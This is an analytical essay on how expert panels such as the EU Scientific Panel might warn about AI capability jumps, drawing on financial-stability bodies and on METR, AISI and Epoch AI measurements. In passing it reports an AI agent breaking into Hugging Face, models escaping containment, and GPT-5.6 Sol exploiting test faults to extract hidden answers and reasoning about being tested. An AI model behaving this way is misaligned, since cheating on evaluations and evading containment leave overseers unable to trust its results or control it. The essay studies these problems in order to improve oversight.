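# How an expert panel should warn about dangerous jumps in AI capability

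## Warning bodies in finance and the new scientific panels on AI

Governments have begun to appoint panels of independent scientists to follow artificial intelligence (AI) and advise on its dangers. A test result or an incident may one day lead such a panel to suspect that the newest AI models can do something dangerous that earlier ones could not, such as break into well-defended computer networks. Its members would then have to decide whether the evidence is good enough to warn now or whether to wait for more, whom to tell, and how to word the warning. The harm may arrive before the warning if they wait too long. But if they warn and nothing happens, ministers and companies will have spent money and attention for no visible return, and may listen less closely the next time.

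A capability jump is a rise in what AI models can do that is clearly larger or faster than expected from the earlier trend. The scientific panels on AI are too new to have much of a record of warning about such jumps. Financial authorities have done comparable work since the 2008 crisis, and much of it is documented in the laws that set out their duties, the warnings they sent and the replies they received.

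### What the 2008 crisis changed

Before the crisis, financial supervisors mostly examined one firm at a time, asking whether a bank held enough capital and whether its borrowers were likely to repay. This approach, called microprudential supervision, can overlook the danger that arises when many firms do the same thing. A bank may be careful to sell bonds to raise cash, but if every bank sells the same bonds in the same week, the price collapses and all of them are worse off. Macroprudential oversight is concerned with the stability of the financial system as a whole.

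In 2008, losses on American mortgages spread through banks, insurers and money markets that few supervisors had studied together. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2010) states that supervision had "failed to anticipate adverse macro-prudential developments" and had let excessive risks build up. Responsibility for monitoring the whole system was split among authorities, and no procedure ensured that anyone identified the risks, warned about them clearly and made sure the warning was acted on.

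In November 2008, the European Commission, the EU's executive, asked a group led by Jacques de Larosière, a former head of the International Monetary Fund, for advice. The group reported in February 2009 and recommended an EU body to oversee risk across the financial system. It added that such oversight means little unless it can somehow change how supervisors treat individual firms.

### The bodies that warn about finance

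The EU responded by creating the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) in Frankfurt. The president of the European Central Bank chairs it, and central bank governors hold most of the votes on its General Board. The heads of the EU's three financial supervisory authorities, a member of the Commission and a few outside experts also vote, while representatives of the national supervisors attend without a vote.

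The ESRB uses a warning to identify a risk and a recommendation to request specific action, with a timeline. It formally sends each to an authority, called the addressee. Neither is legally binding, but an addressee that does not follow a recommendation must justify its inaction (the "act or explain" rule). The ESRB's public *Warnings* page lists twenty warnings since 2016. Eighteen went to individual countries, in three rounds, about their housing markets. The other two are a September 2022 general warning about the financial system and a June 2026 warning about cyberattacks that use the most advanced AI models.

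Britain gave the job of warning about risks to the financial system to its central bank. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee includes senior Bank officials, the head of the Financial Conduct Authority, outside experts and a non-voting Treasury member. It can recommend action to almost anyone, and on a limited set of matters, such as caps on risky mortgage lending, it can give the UK regulators binding directions. In the United States, Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council in 2010, a committee of regulators chaired by the Treasury secretary. The council reports each year on emerging threats. It can also recommend stricter standards to its member agencies and place a large non-bank firm under Federal Reserve supervision.

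Three international institutions also issue warnings, with less formal force. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to governments and monitors their economies. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) in Basel serves central banks and publishes research on credit and asset prices. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from the main economies. When EU legislators set up the ESRB, they said they expected the IMF and the FSB to give early warnings of global risks. Some of these warnings come in letters to ministers. Andrew Bailey, who chairs the FSB and is also governor of the Bank of England, sent one before an October meeting in Bangkok (Bailey, 2026, *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*). *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins* (Basar, 2026) lists volatile government bonds,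 private credit and AI among the risks that the FSB highlighted that month.

### The panels that study AI

The closest AI counterpart to the ESRB is the EU Scientific Panel, which supports the AI Office, a part of the European Commission. The AI Office enforces the special rules for general-purpose models in the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. General-purpose models can competently do a wide range of tasks, and other companies can build them into their own products. The Commission announced in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) that it had appointed 60 independent experts to the panel on 1 June 2026. Members serve renewable two-year terms. According to the Commission, most work in academia and the rest in independent research, civil society or organisations linked to the public sector. The members put forward Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair.

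artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) lists the panel's tasks. Members help to develop methods for testing what models can do, advise on which models fall under the strictest rules, support national authorities on request, and may carry out model evaluations themselves. They can also alert the AI Office to risks.

Such a formal alert is called a qualified alert, and *Article 90*, a page of the European Commission's online edition of the AI Act, sets out its terms. The panel may send one when it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions for the Act's strictest category. That is a fairly low standard, well short of proof. The alert must identify a contact at the company and give the relevant facts and the panel's reasons. Under the European Commission's *Commission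 Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), members may start preparing an alert at any time without waiting for the AI Office to ask.

After an alert, the Commission may demand documents from the company, evaluate the model and request changes. It gained the power to demand access to the most advanced models on 2 August 2026. The evaluation unit had fewer people than the panel at that point, with 36 staff according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

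The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel) has 40 members who serve three-year terms. The General Assembly appointed them on 12 February 2026 in a recorded vote requested by the United States, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, co-chair the panel. It launched a preliminary first report in New York on 1 July 2026, according to the CADE Project's *The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence*.

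The United Nations' *FAQ* is generous in describing the panel as an "early-warning system". In the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), governments asked the panel for one annual summary report that synthesises existing research and is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". They also confined it to non-military matters, a limit that is awkward to apply to a skill such as computer hacking, which both criminals and armies can use. The closest thing to a warning in the mandate is the thematic brief, which the panel may write as it deems necessary but which no government has to answer. UN officials treat these briefs as separate publications, but the General Assembly's wording, which refers to an annual report "including thematic briefs", leaves some doubt about whether the panel could issue one alone in the middle of the year.

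The International AI Safety Report is older than both panels. It grew out of the AI safety summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Bengio chairs it, about a hundred experts contribute, and nominees of some thirty governments and international organisations advise them. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Shorter updates have come out in between, because a yearly report goes out of date quickly in this field. The report assesses evidence and leaves policy to governments.

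Bengio also sits on the EU Scientific Panel, which makes him a member of all three groups. One member out of 60, or out of 40, does not decide a panel's conclusions, but a minister who hears the same concern from all three groups should not count it as three fully separate opinions.

The EU Scientific Panel is the only one of the three that can issue a formal warning. The UN Panel and the International AI Safety Report can only provide assessments, however alarming their findings are.

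| Body | Strongest formal instrument | Who receives it | Regular rhythm |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESRB | Warning, or recommendation with a timeline | The EU, member states, supervisors | Meets at least four times a year |
| Financial Policy Committee (UK) | Binding direction on some matters, otherwise recommendation | Mainly UK regulators | Meets at least four times a year |
| Financial Stability Oversight Council (US) | Recommendation, or stricter supervision of a named firm | US regulators, the firm | Meets at least quarterly |
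| IMF and FSB | Joint early warning exercise, without binding force | Finance ministers and central bank governors | Twice a year |
| BIS | Published analysis | Central banks, the public | Annual and quarterly publications |
| EU Scientific Panel | Qualified alert | AI Office | At any time |
| UN Panel | Report and thematic briefs | UN member states | Once a year |
| International AI Safety Report | Published assessment | Governments, the public | About once a year, with updates |

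These bodies differ more on de Larosière's condition than in size or prestige. A qualified alert goes to an office that can demand documents from a particular company and eventually require it to act, while a UN report goes to governments that may not have such an office.

The ESRB and the EU Scientific Panel also differ in who does the warning. Most voting members of the ESRB's board run the institutions that collect the data and regulate the banks, and they often meet with the people they are warning. That gives them knowledge and influence, but probably also makes them somewhat reluctant to embarrass a colleague. Members of the EU Scientific Panel have no agency to protect, but they also have no supervisors of their own to send into a company.

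### Two definitions of systemic risk

EU law gives the term "systemic risk" different meanings in finance and AI. In finance, the current text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, defines it as "a risk of disruption in the financial system" that could seriously damage the EU's internal market and the wider economy of the EU or a single member state.

The European Commission's *Article 3* defines systemic risk for the AI Act as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", meaning from the model's developer through the companies that build on it to their customers.

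In *Regulating Uncertainty*, Samuel Carey (2025), a legal scholar at Stockholm University, contrasts systemic risk in finance with systemic risk in AI. He argues that financial systemic risk arises within the financial system, when one institution fails and its ties to others pull them down. AI's systemic risks come partly from the technology itself and partly from its contact with society, so the category ranges from damaged infrastructure to the erosion of democracy. Carey thinks the term "systemic risk" now stands in for uncertainty about AI in general.

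This breadth makes a panel's work harder. An ESRB economist knows roughly where to look, namely at debts, prices and the links between institutions. The EU Scientific Panel's initial work covers evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation and other social risks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. Few people are expert in more than one or two of these.

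The Act defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the threshold rises whenever the leading developers improve their models. A model could fall below it within a year without having become any less dangerous. Two other provisions reduce this problem. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations has high-impact capabilities, and that number is fixed. The panel may also send an alert about a concrete risk at Union level without first showing that the model is among the most advanced.

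### Where the comparison with finance holds

Some politicians already borrow the financial model, or at least its vocabulary. Canada wants a global "technology stability board" for AI. *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, told reporters in December 2026 that something of the kind had to be set up very quickly. Prime Minister Mark Carney, who is promoting the idea with Solomon, chaired the Financial Stability Board (FSB) from 2011 to 2018. An open letter to EU leaders, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), asks them to support the Canadian proposal.

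AI panels have good reason to borrow from warning bodies in finance. Financial crises are rare, and so far AI disasters are too. This makes warning difficult, because when an event's base rate (how often it occurs in general) is low, even a good indicator will raise many false alarms. Central bankers have had to keep their credibility through long quiet periods, and an AI panel can expect to have to do the same.

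Many people in both fields also have a stake in what a warning body concludes. Banks earn most in the boom that precedes a crash, and governments benefit from the growth. AI companies want to sell their newest models, and governments want to host the industry. The open letter objects that the AI Act's most demanding obligations depend on what companies declare about themselves. Carey makes a related criticism, that the Act leaves companies to define much of what systemic risk means. Rules in both fields keep industry employees off the warning body, but much of the evidence still comes from the industry.

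Trouble can also spread from firm to firm. In 2009 the IMF, the BIS and the FSB advised the G20 to judge an institution's importance by its size, by how easily others could replace its services, and by its links to the rest of the system. These criteria work quite well for a model that thousands of companies have built into their products, since all of them would be affected at once if it failed or someone tampered with it. But the criteria are a poor guide to dangerous capabilities. An AI panel that ranked models by size and connections would miss a model with few users and no important customers that could still help one attacker shut down a hospital network.

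### Where the comparison is weak

Economists can test a proposed indicator against well over a hundred banking crises since 1970, but AI has no similar record. In August 2025, Carey called the systemic risks of general-purpose models "speculative, diffuse" compared with a documented case such as the mortgage crisis. That judgement is now somewhat dated. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and in the autumn the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about every instance in which their models had escaped containment. These events give a panel something to study. But there are few of them, they were small compared with the 2008 crisis, and the companies have since replaced or changed the models involved, so a statistical threshold derived from them would mean very little.

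Access to data differs as much. EU law requires supervisors, central banks and statistics offices to give the ESRB the data it needs, and those authorities have collected figures from thousands of banks for decades. The few companies able to train new AI models hold the most informative facts about them, and the EU Scientific Panel has to request those facts through the AI Office. The law may also have a gap, because the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A capability jump will normally appear first in such a model, inside the company that trained it. It is unclear from the Act's wording alone how far a qualified alert could cover models at that stage.

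Speed may be the hardest difference to manage. Housing risks build up over years, so the ESRB had time to wait nine to thirteen weeks between adopting its housing warnings and publishing them, while the countries concerned wrote their replies. It published its 2026 warning on AI after twelve days, which suggests that it chose the slower pace to suit housing. In AI, a new model can change the situation within weeks. A panel that waits for a worrying result before discussing what counts as evidence will probably still be discussing it when the next model comes out. Its members need to agree beforehand on which measurements to follow and how large a change would surprise them.

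## Deciding what to watch and recognising a capability jump

The EU Scientific Panel can issue a qualified alert on either of two grounds in Article 90(1) of the AI Act, and what it needs to measure depends on which one it uses. The first is a concrete risk at Union level, which concerns harm. The second, in the European Commission's text of the article, refers to Article 51, which sets out which models belong to the Act's strictest category. The panel can use this second ground to send an alert about a model's classification before anyone can describe the harm.

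### The classification ground and training compute

The European Commission's *Article 51* places a model in the strictest category if technical tools, "including indicators and benchmarks", show that it has high-impact capabilities. The Commission can also place a model there by deciding that its capabilities or impact are equivalent, and a qualified alert can prompt that decision. The criteria for this decision, listed in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13*, begin with the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the quality or size of the training data, and the amount of computation used in training.

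The Act also uses computation as a shortcut, presuming that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 operations. The threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). A company may contest the presumption by using evidence of its model's capabilities to show that the model poses no systemic risk, as *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), from Technology's Legal Edge, explains.

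The main advantage of training compute is that it is known before any test result. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that developers plan large training runs well ahead, so they should know that a model will pass the threshold before they finish it.

Crossing the compute threshold in Article 51 is a weak sign of a jump. Nearly every model that a panel would worry about is probably above it already, so crossing it tells the panel little. Compute also measures what goes into a model rather than what the model can do. Article 51 allows for this by requiring the Commission to amend the thresholds when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary, but the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still set the threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations.

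Some gains also come without a new model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, saw this with Claude Mythos Preview, which the company Anthropic announced in April 2026. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later saved version of the same model completed an attack simulation that the earlier version had failed to complete. The model also did better when AISI let it generate more text while working on a problem, which takes computation that the training total doesn't include.

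If a leading company's newest model is already in the strictest category, the AI Office learns nothing from an alert that it belongs there, so an alert about a jump at such a company will usually have to rest on the concrete-risk ground. The classification ground is more useful for a model that falls below the compute threshold but turns out to be unexpectedly capable.

### Four links between a capability and harm

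To show a concrete risk, the panel needs to establish four things beyond a high test score. The model must actually have the capability. Someone who would misuse the capability must be able to access it, unless the model might act harmfully without being told to. Something valuable must be exposed to that capability. And the damage must be able to spread beyond the first victim, or the risk will hardly be one "at Union level".

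Each of these links needs its own evidence, and for Mythos Preview the evidence was uneven. AISI's tests were good evidence of capability. Access was narrow at first, because Anthropic gave the model only to selected organisations in Project Glasswing, a programme for securing important software. Within weeks, however, OpenAI launched a model with similar results on some of the same tests. Exposure was the least certain link. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* concludes only that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network. It remained unknown whether the model could break into a well-defended one. A simulation of a single company's network also cannot measure spread, because a flaw in a widely used program exposes every organisation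 that runs it.

A panel of AI researchers will tend to know most about capability and least about exposure, so it should record its confidence in each link separately and ask people who defend networks, or run hospitals and banks, about the links it cannot judge. A panel that watched only test scores would also miss increases in danger that happen without any model improving, for instance when a company opens a restricted model to the public or a thief copies it.

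### What each indicator can show

Six kinds of indicator bear on the capability link, though incident reports also bear on the others.

| Indicator | When it usually moves | Main way it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | Around a model's release | They stop rising once models get nearly everything right |
| Length of tasks completed | Weeks after release | Too few long tasks, and cheating |
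| Composite indices | Once enough benchmark results are public | They hide which skill has moved |
| Company capability thresholds | Possibly before release | The company interprets its own threshold |
| Expert forecasts | Months ahead | They lean on the recent trend |
| Incident reports | After harm or a near miss | They depend on who looks and who discloses |

Benchmarks are fixed sets of problems with known answers. They give early evidence of a jump because developers and testers run them around a model's launch, and a hard benchmark can register a large change. No model could complete AISI's expert-level hacking exercises before April 2025, and a year later Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts. But a benchmark becomes less useful as models approach the top score, which researchers call saturation. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that Mythos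 Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 looked about equal on several cyber benchmarks because both were close to the maximum. Harder benchmarks later showed a clear gap between them in writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a known weakness.

A low score can also mislead if the testers have not got the best out of the model, a problem researchers call weak elicitation. AISI limits each task in its standard cyber suite to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) so that it can compare models over time. Recent models succeed so often without the cap that AISI cannot calculate a trend, but the capped results understate what an attacker with a bigger token budget could do. A panel should probably ask for both kinds of run, using the capped runs to judge change over time and the uncapped runs to judge danger.

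### METR's time horizons

The best-known measure of task length is the time horizon, developed by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. A model with a two-hour horizon should succeed half the time at tasks that take a human expert two hours, however long the model takes. METR times people on software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, runs each model six times per task, and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that a model with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do any eight-hour job, because the test tasks are tidier than most work and a computer can check the answers.

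The latest figures are from November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a horizon of about one human working week and that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. METR's update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), warns that measuring these capabilities is also becoming more difficult.

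The update also includes work that a computer cannot mark. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations. Its staff found none of the results useful, though they rated newer models "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below" a year earlier. Other critics think the horizons exaggerate what models can do at work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) puts the task lengths that analysts derive from general capability scores, at 80% reliability, at 33 times what OpenAI finds on its own internal work and 41 times what Google finds. This is a serious objection to forecasts about jobs, but it matters less for hacking, where success is often easy to check because the attacker either gains access or does not.

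The larger difficulty for a panel looking for jumps is that METR's trend is more certain than its individual measurements. In the pseudonymous reanalysis *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error of plausible size in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Recognising a jump depends on the newest measurement, which is usually the least certain.

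METR's time-horizon estimates have changed substantially even for the same models. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that when METR replaced part of its task suite in January 2026, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR later corrected a statistical mistake, which cut its estimates for recent models by up to 20% and affected older ones less, according to *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).

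Cheating can matter more than any of this. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited faults in the test environment more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a horizon of about 11 hours. Discarding the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours.

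METR did not regard any of these numbers as a robust measurement. It based its judgement that the model was not far ahead of its rivals partly on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That was reasonable for METR's purpose, but a panel deciding whether a model has broken from the trend cannot use the trend as evidence that it has not.

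The model also reasoned about METR's test environment. A model that recognises it is being tested may behave better than usual or deliberately do worse, so a low score is weaker evidence of safety than it used to be.

### Composite indices, company thresholds, forecasts and incidents

A composite index combines many benchmarks into one scale. This partly solves the problem of saturation, because hard tests can separate the strongest models while easy ones still place the older models. The research group Epoch AI publishes a widely used one, the Epoch Capabilities Index. But models that rank high on the index can still do disappointing work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's own office, and none, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard expected of an employee. An index can also rise because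 models get better at mathematics while their hacking skill stays the same, so a panel worried about one danger needs an index for that domain.

Company thresholds could in principle give the earliest notice of all, since the developer can test a model before anyone outside has seen it. Anthropic's safety policy has one for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The company will treat it as met when overall capabilities advance twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and when AI plausibly explains the difference. In a securities filing in early November 2026 Anthropic stated that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from a METR report published the same week that Anthropic had already crossed it. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the report.)

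The disagreement is hard for an outsider to settle. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that progress had roughly doubled in speed since October 2025, with a range from about 1.3 to 3 times. A threshold of two lies well inside that range. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. A company's statement that it is close to its own threshold is therefore a good reason to start an inquiry, but a statement that it is still below the threshold deserves less weight.

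Experts' forecasts look furthest ahead, but recent ones have been too low. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the best time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be under about 40. By early March, after a single new model, the forecast felt "much too conservative" to her (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). If GPT-6 Astra's working week means 40 hours, the November figure had already reached the top of that range, though METR had changed its tasks in the meantime. Forecasts are still useful to a panel because, when written down beforehand, they record what the members expected, so nobody can decide afterwards that a surprising result was obvious.

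Incident reports come last, often after harm. But they cover all four links at once, because a real break-in proves that the capability existed, that something could use it and that a real system was exposed. The number of reports is a poor guide, though, because it rises when more people look and falls when companies keep quiet. After testing GPT-5.6 Sol, METR said it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to evade detection.

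### Testing for a break in the trend

Suppose the length of tasks that the best models complete has doubled every four months on average, with a standard deviation of 0.4 doublings per four-month period. The best model now completes tasks four times as long as the best one did four months ago. Is that a jump?

A fourfold rise is two doublings, and the trend predicted one. Dividing the excess by the usual scatter gives

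z = (2 − 1) / 0.4 = 2.5

so the result is 2.5 standard deviations above trend. If the scatter follows a normal distribution, luck alone would produce a result at least this high about 0.6% of the time. With three such periods a year, that is roughly once in fifty years, which sounds like strong evidence.

But a panel will not watch only one indicator. If it follows 20 and they are independent of each other, the chance that at least one of them shows a break this large by luck is

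1 − (1 − 0.0062)^20 ≈ 0.12

or about 12%. Repeating the exercise three times a year brings the chance of at least one such fluke during the year to about 31%. A panel that went through 20 charts and reported the most alarming one would soon have something to report, whether or not anything had happened.

Real AI indicators are far from independent. Donahue (2026), in *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, found that general capability scores accounted for almost all the variation in METR's horizons across 14 recent models (an R² of 0.977). Twenty indicators this closely related would behave more like one or two. The chance of a fluke would fall back towards 0.6%, but agreement among several of them would provide little extra evidence.

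The 0.6% figure is too low, because panels will have few past observations from which to estimate the scatter. With only ten earlier periods, the chance of such a result by luck is nearer 2%. If a panel tracks 20 independent indicators, the chance that at least one produces such a result by luck is then about a third.

Measurement error can also be larger than the scatter. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later, had one of about twelve. A trend that doubled every four months would have predicted 7.7 hours. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the result was consistent with the trend, even though twelve hours on its own looks like a clear break.

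Some doublings of a model's time horizon are also easier than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes differ little in how hard they are for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model whose time horizon rises through the 2 to 30 minute range can appear to jump even though it has improved at the usual pace.

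Another problem is that an analyst who picks the date of a jump after looking at the chart can more or less pick its size. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a forecaster's analysis of Epoch AI's general index, compared how fast scores rose before and after a chosen turning point. Growth became 1.86 times as fast when the turning point was set at Opus 4.5, and 4.28 times as fast when it was set at Opus 4.6, one model later.

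The best protection is to settle the method in advance. A panel could name a handful of indicators for each danger, state the trend and scatter it expects, and set a date after which new results no longer change that baseline. If a result rises well above the trend, the panel could ask a second group to test the same model on fresh tasks before treating the result as real. How far above trend a result must be before the panel acts depends on the harm a false alarm or a missed jump would do, so it cannot be calculated from the trend and scatter alone.

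### The jump in cyber capability in spring 2026

Mythos Preview is the best test case for this so far, because several organisations measured the same model. Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026 and claimed a leap in its ability to find and exploit software vulnerabilities.

Some public indicators had already pointed to faster progress. METR's January revision made recent progress look faster than its old estimate of one doubling every seven months. The commentary *METR time horizons now 10x year* noted the change early in 2026, though it predicted that the pace would slow again that year or the next. Opus 4.6 followed, and in March Cotra admitted that her forecast was too low. These indicators measured programming and general autonomy, but they were relevant to hacking. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI sees cyberattack skill as increasingly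 a by-product of such general improvements.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. This was the most informative cyber figure, but AISI kept it internal until after Mythos Preview had appeared. A panel in regular contact with AISI could have known two months before the announcement that the trend had steepened, which it could not have learned from published work.

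AISI then tested Mythos Preview in two ways. The first was a set of hacking exercises that each test one skill in isolation, and the model scored 73% on the expert tasks. The second was an attack on a simulated company network called The Last Ones, which takes 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full control and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. AISI gave the model access to the network and told it to attack. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed on a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which represents industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network, so the failure is little evidence of how well it can attack industrial systems.

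Anthropic had estimated that another company would need six to eighteen months to release a model with similar cyber skills, but about three weeks after the announcement, AISI reported that GPT-5.5 had also completed The Last Ones. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that it succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts, though AISI later gave the figure as 3. The newer version of Mythos Preview then completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10.

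Both models were well above AISI's earlier trends, including the steeper one from February. AISI could not tell whether they were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend. The February doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever single earlier model was left out, so the baseline did not depend on one odd result. The top of the scale was much less reliable because it relied on six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with the token cap.

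In June Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into a single index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Since even the low end of the interval for Mythos Preview is above trend, this is good evidence of a jump, but mainly in writing exploits, which most of the benchmarks test.

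The evidence on finding new vulnerabilities is weaker, and the sceptics' doubts are reasonable here. Across 21 organisations, reports of serious vulnerabilities were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing provided up to $100 million of credits for using Anthropic's models, so many more people were searching, and earlier models might have found the same flaws with the same funding. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, had already used other AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability in their code and raised four false positives. A panel that measured capability directly by the number of vulnerabilities reported would have overstated the jump.

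So the direction of change was visible before April, but its size was not, and even Anthropic was surprised by how quickly a competitor followed. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* says that its writer had written about the future pace of AI shortly before and "completely failed to anticipate this". Confirmation was also slow. METR added Mythos Preview to its chart a month after the announcement, and then only in an early version. It said the same day that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Epoch AI published its analysis nine weeks after the announcement, in the same month as the ESRB's warning about such models.

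There is good reason to doubt that current tests would catch the next jump in capability in advance. AISI expects simulations without defenders to stop distinguishing between the best models, and it is building harder ones. It also accepts that its evidence cannot show when AI will reach a particular threshold. METR considers it impossible to rule out, with ordinary tests before release, that a model has learned to hide misbehaviour, because this requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

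However, some measures give more warning than others. On The Last Ones, the share of attempts that completed the attack rose from zero to 30% with one model, so anyone watching only that number would have had no warning. The average number of steps completed rose only from 16 to 22. Opus 4.6 was already getting halfway through the attack in February, so a panel tracking partial progress on tasks no model could yet finish would have had reason to ask what the next model could do.

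## Getting information that companies hold

Most evidence about new AI models comes out late, as AISI's February estimate of cyber progress did. A company trains a model, tests it, often lets its own staff use it, and publishes results when it launches a product. Outside researchers usually start measuring after the launch. Some models never go on sale, and the company may never publish their results.

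A panel that waits for publications can confirm and explain a jump, as Epoch AI did for Mythos Preview, but it will rarely be early enough to warn about one. To warn in time, it needs facts that only the developer has, and a way to get them within weeks.

### How the ESRB gets its data

The ESRB can ask the EU's three financial supervisory authorities for information under Article 15 of its founding regulation. According to an ESRB decision on data collection, this information is "as a rule in summary or aggregate form", so that nobody can identify individual firms.

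The ESRB's *Building on a decade of success* (2024), a review by a High-Level Group of its own senior members, describes how the ESRB gets its data. Some data arrive automatically, including records of derivatives trades, investment funds and individual loans, but the balance sheets of banks and insurers do not. To get figures on a single firm, the ESRB has to explain why that firm matters to the whole system and consult the supervisory authority on whether the request is justified and proportionate. The authority may ask for further justification, but should then hand the data over. If it doesn't, the ESRB can ask central banks, national supervisors and statistics offices instead, though it has never needed to.

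The supervisory authorities have met every request, yet the group called the process "cumbersome and slow". In the market turmoil of March 2020, and again in March 2023, the ESRB could not see how risks on the two sides of banks' and insurers' balance sheets were interacting. During the energy crisis of 2022 it lacked the trading data to analyse what was happening. The group recommended immediate and automatic sharing. (The EU has since amended the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010* (2010), with a consolidated text dated 10 November 2025, so the group's account describes the rules as they stood in 2024.)

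The group's main argument for automatic access applies just as well to AI. Analysts who already have the data can look for a risk without knowing in advance where it will emerge, but if they have to justify each request, they must first suspect something specific.

### The EU Scientific Panel's route to company documents

The EU Scientific Panel also has to justify each request. Articles 15 to 17 of the European Commission's Implementing Regulation 2025/454 set out the route:

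1. A rapporteur, the member in charge of a particular panel task, writes the request. It must show that the rapporteur cannot do the task without the information and that it asks for no more than the task needs.
2. At least a third of the members authorise the rapporteur to send it. On a panel of 60, that is 20 people.
3. The AI Office assesses whether the request is necessary and proportionate, taking trade secrets into account. It has two weeks from the day it receives a complete request.
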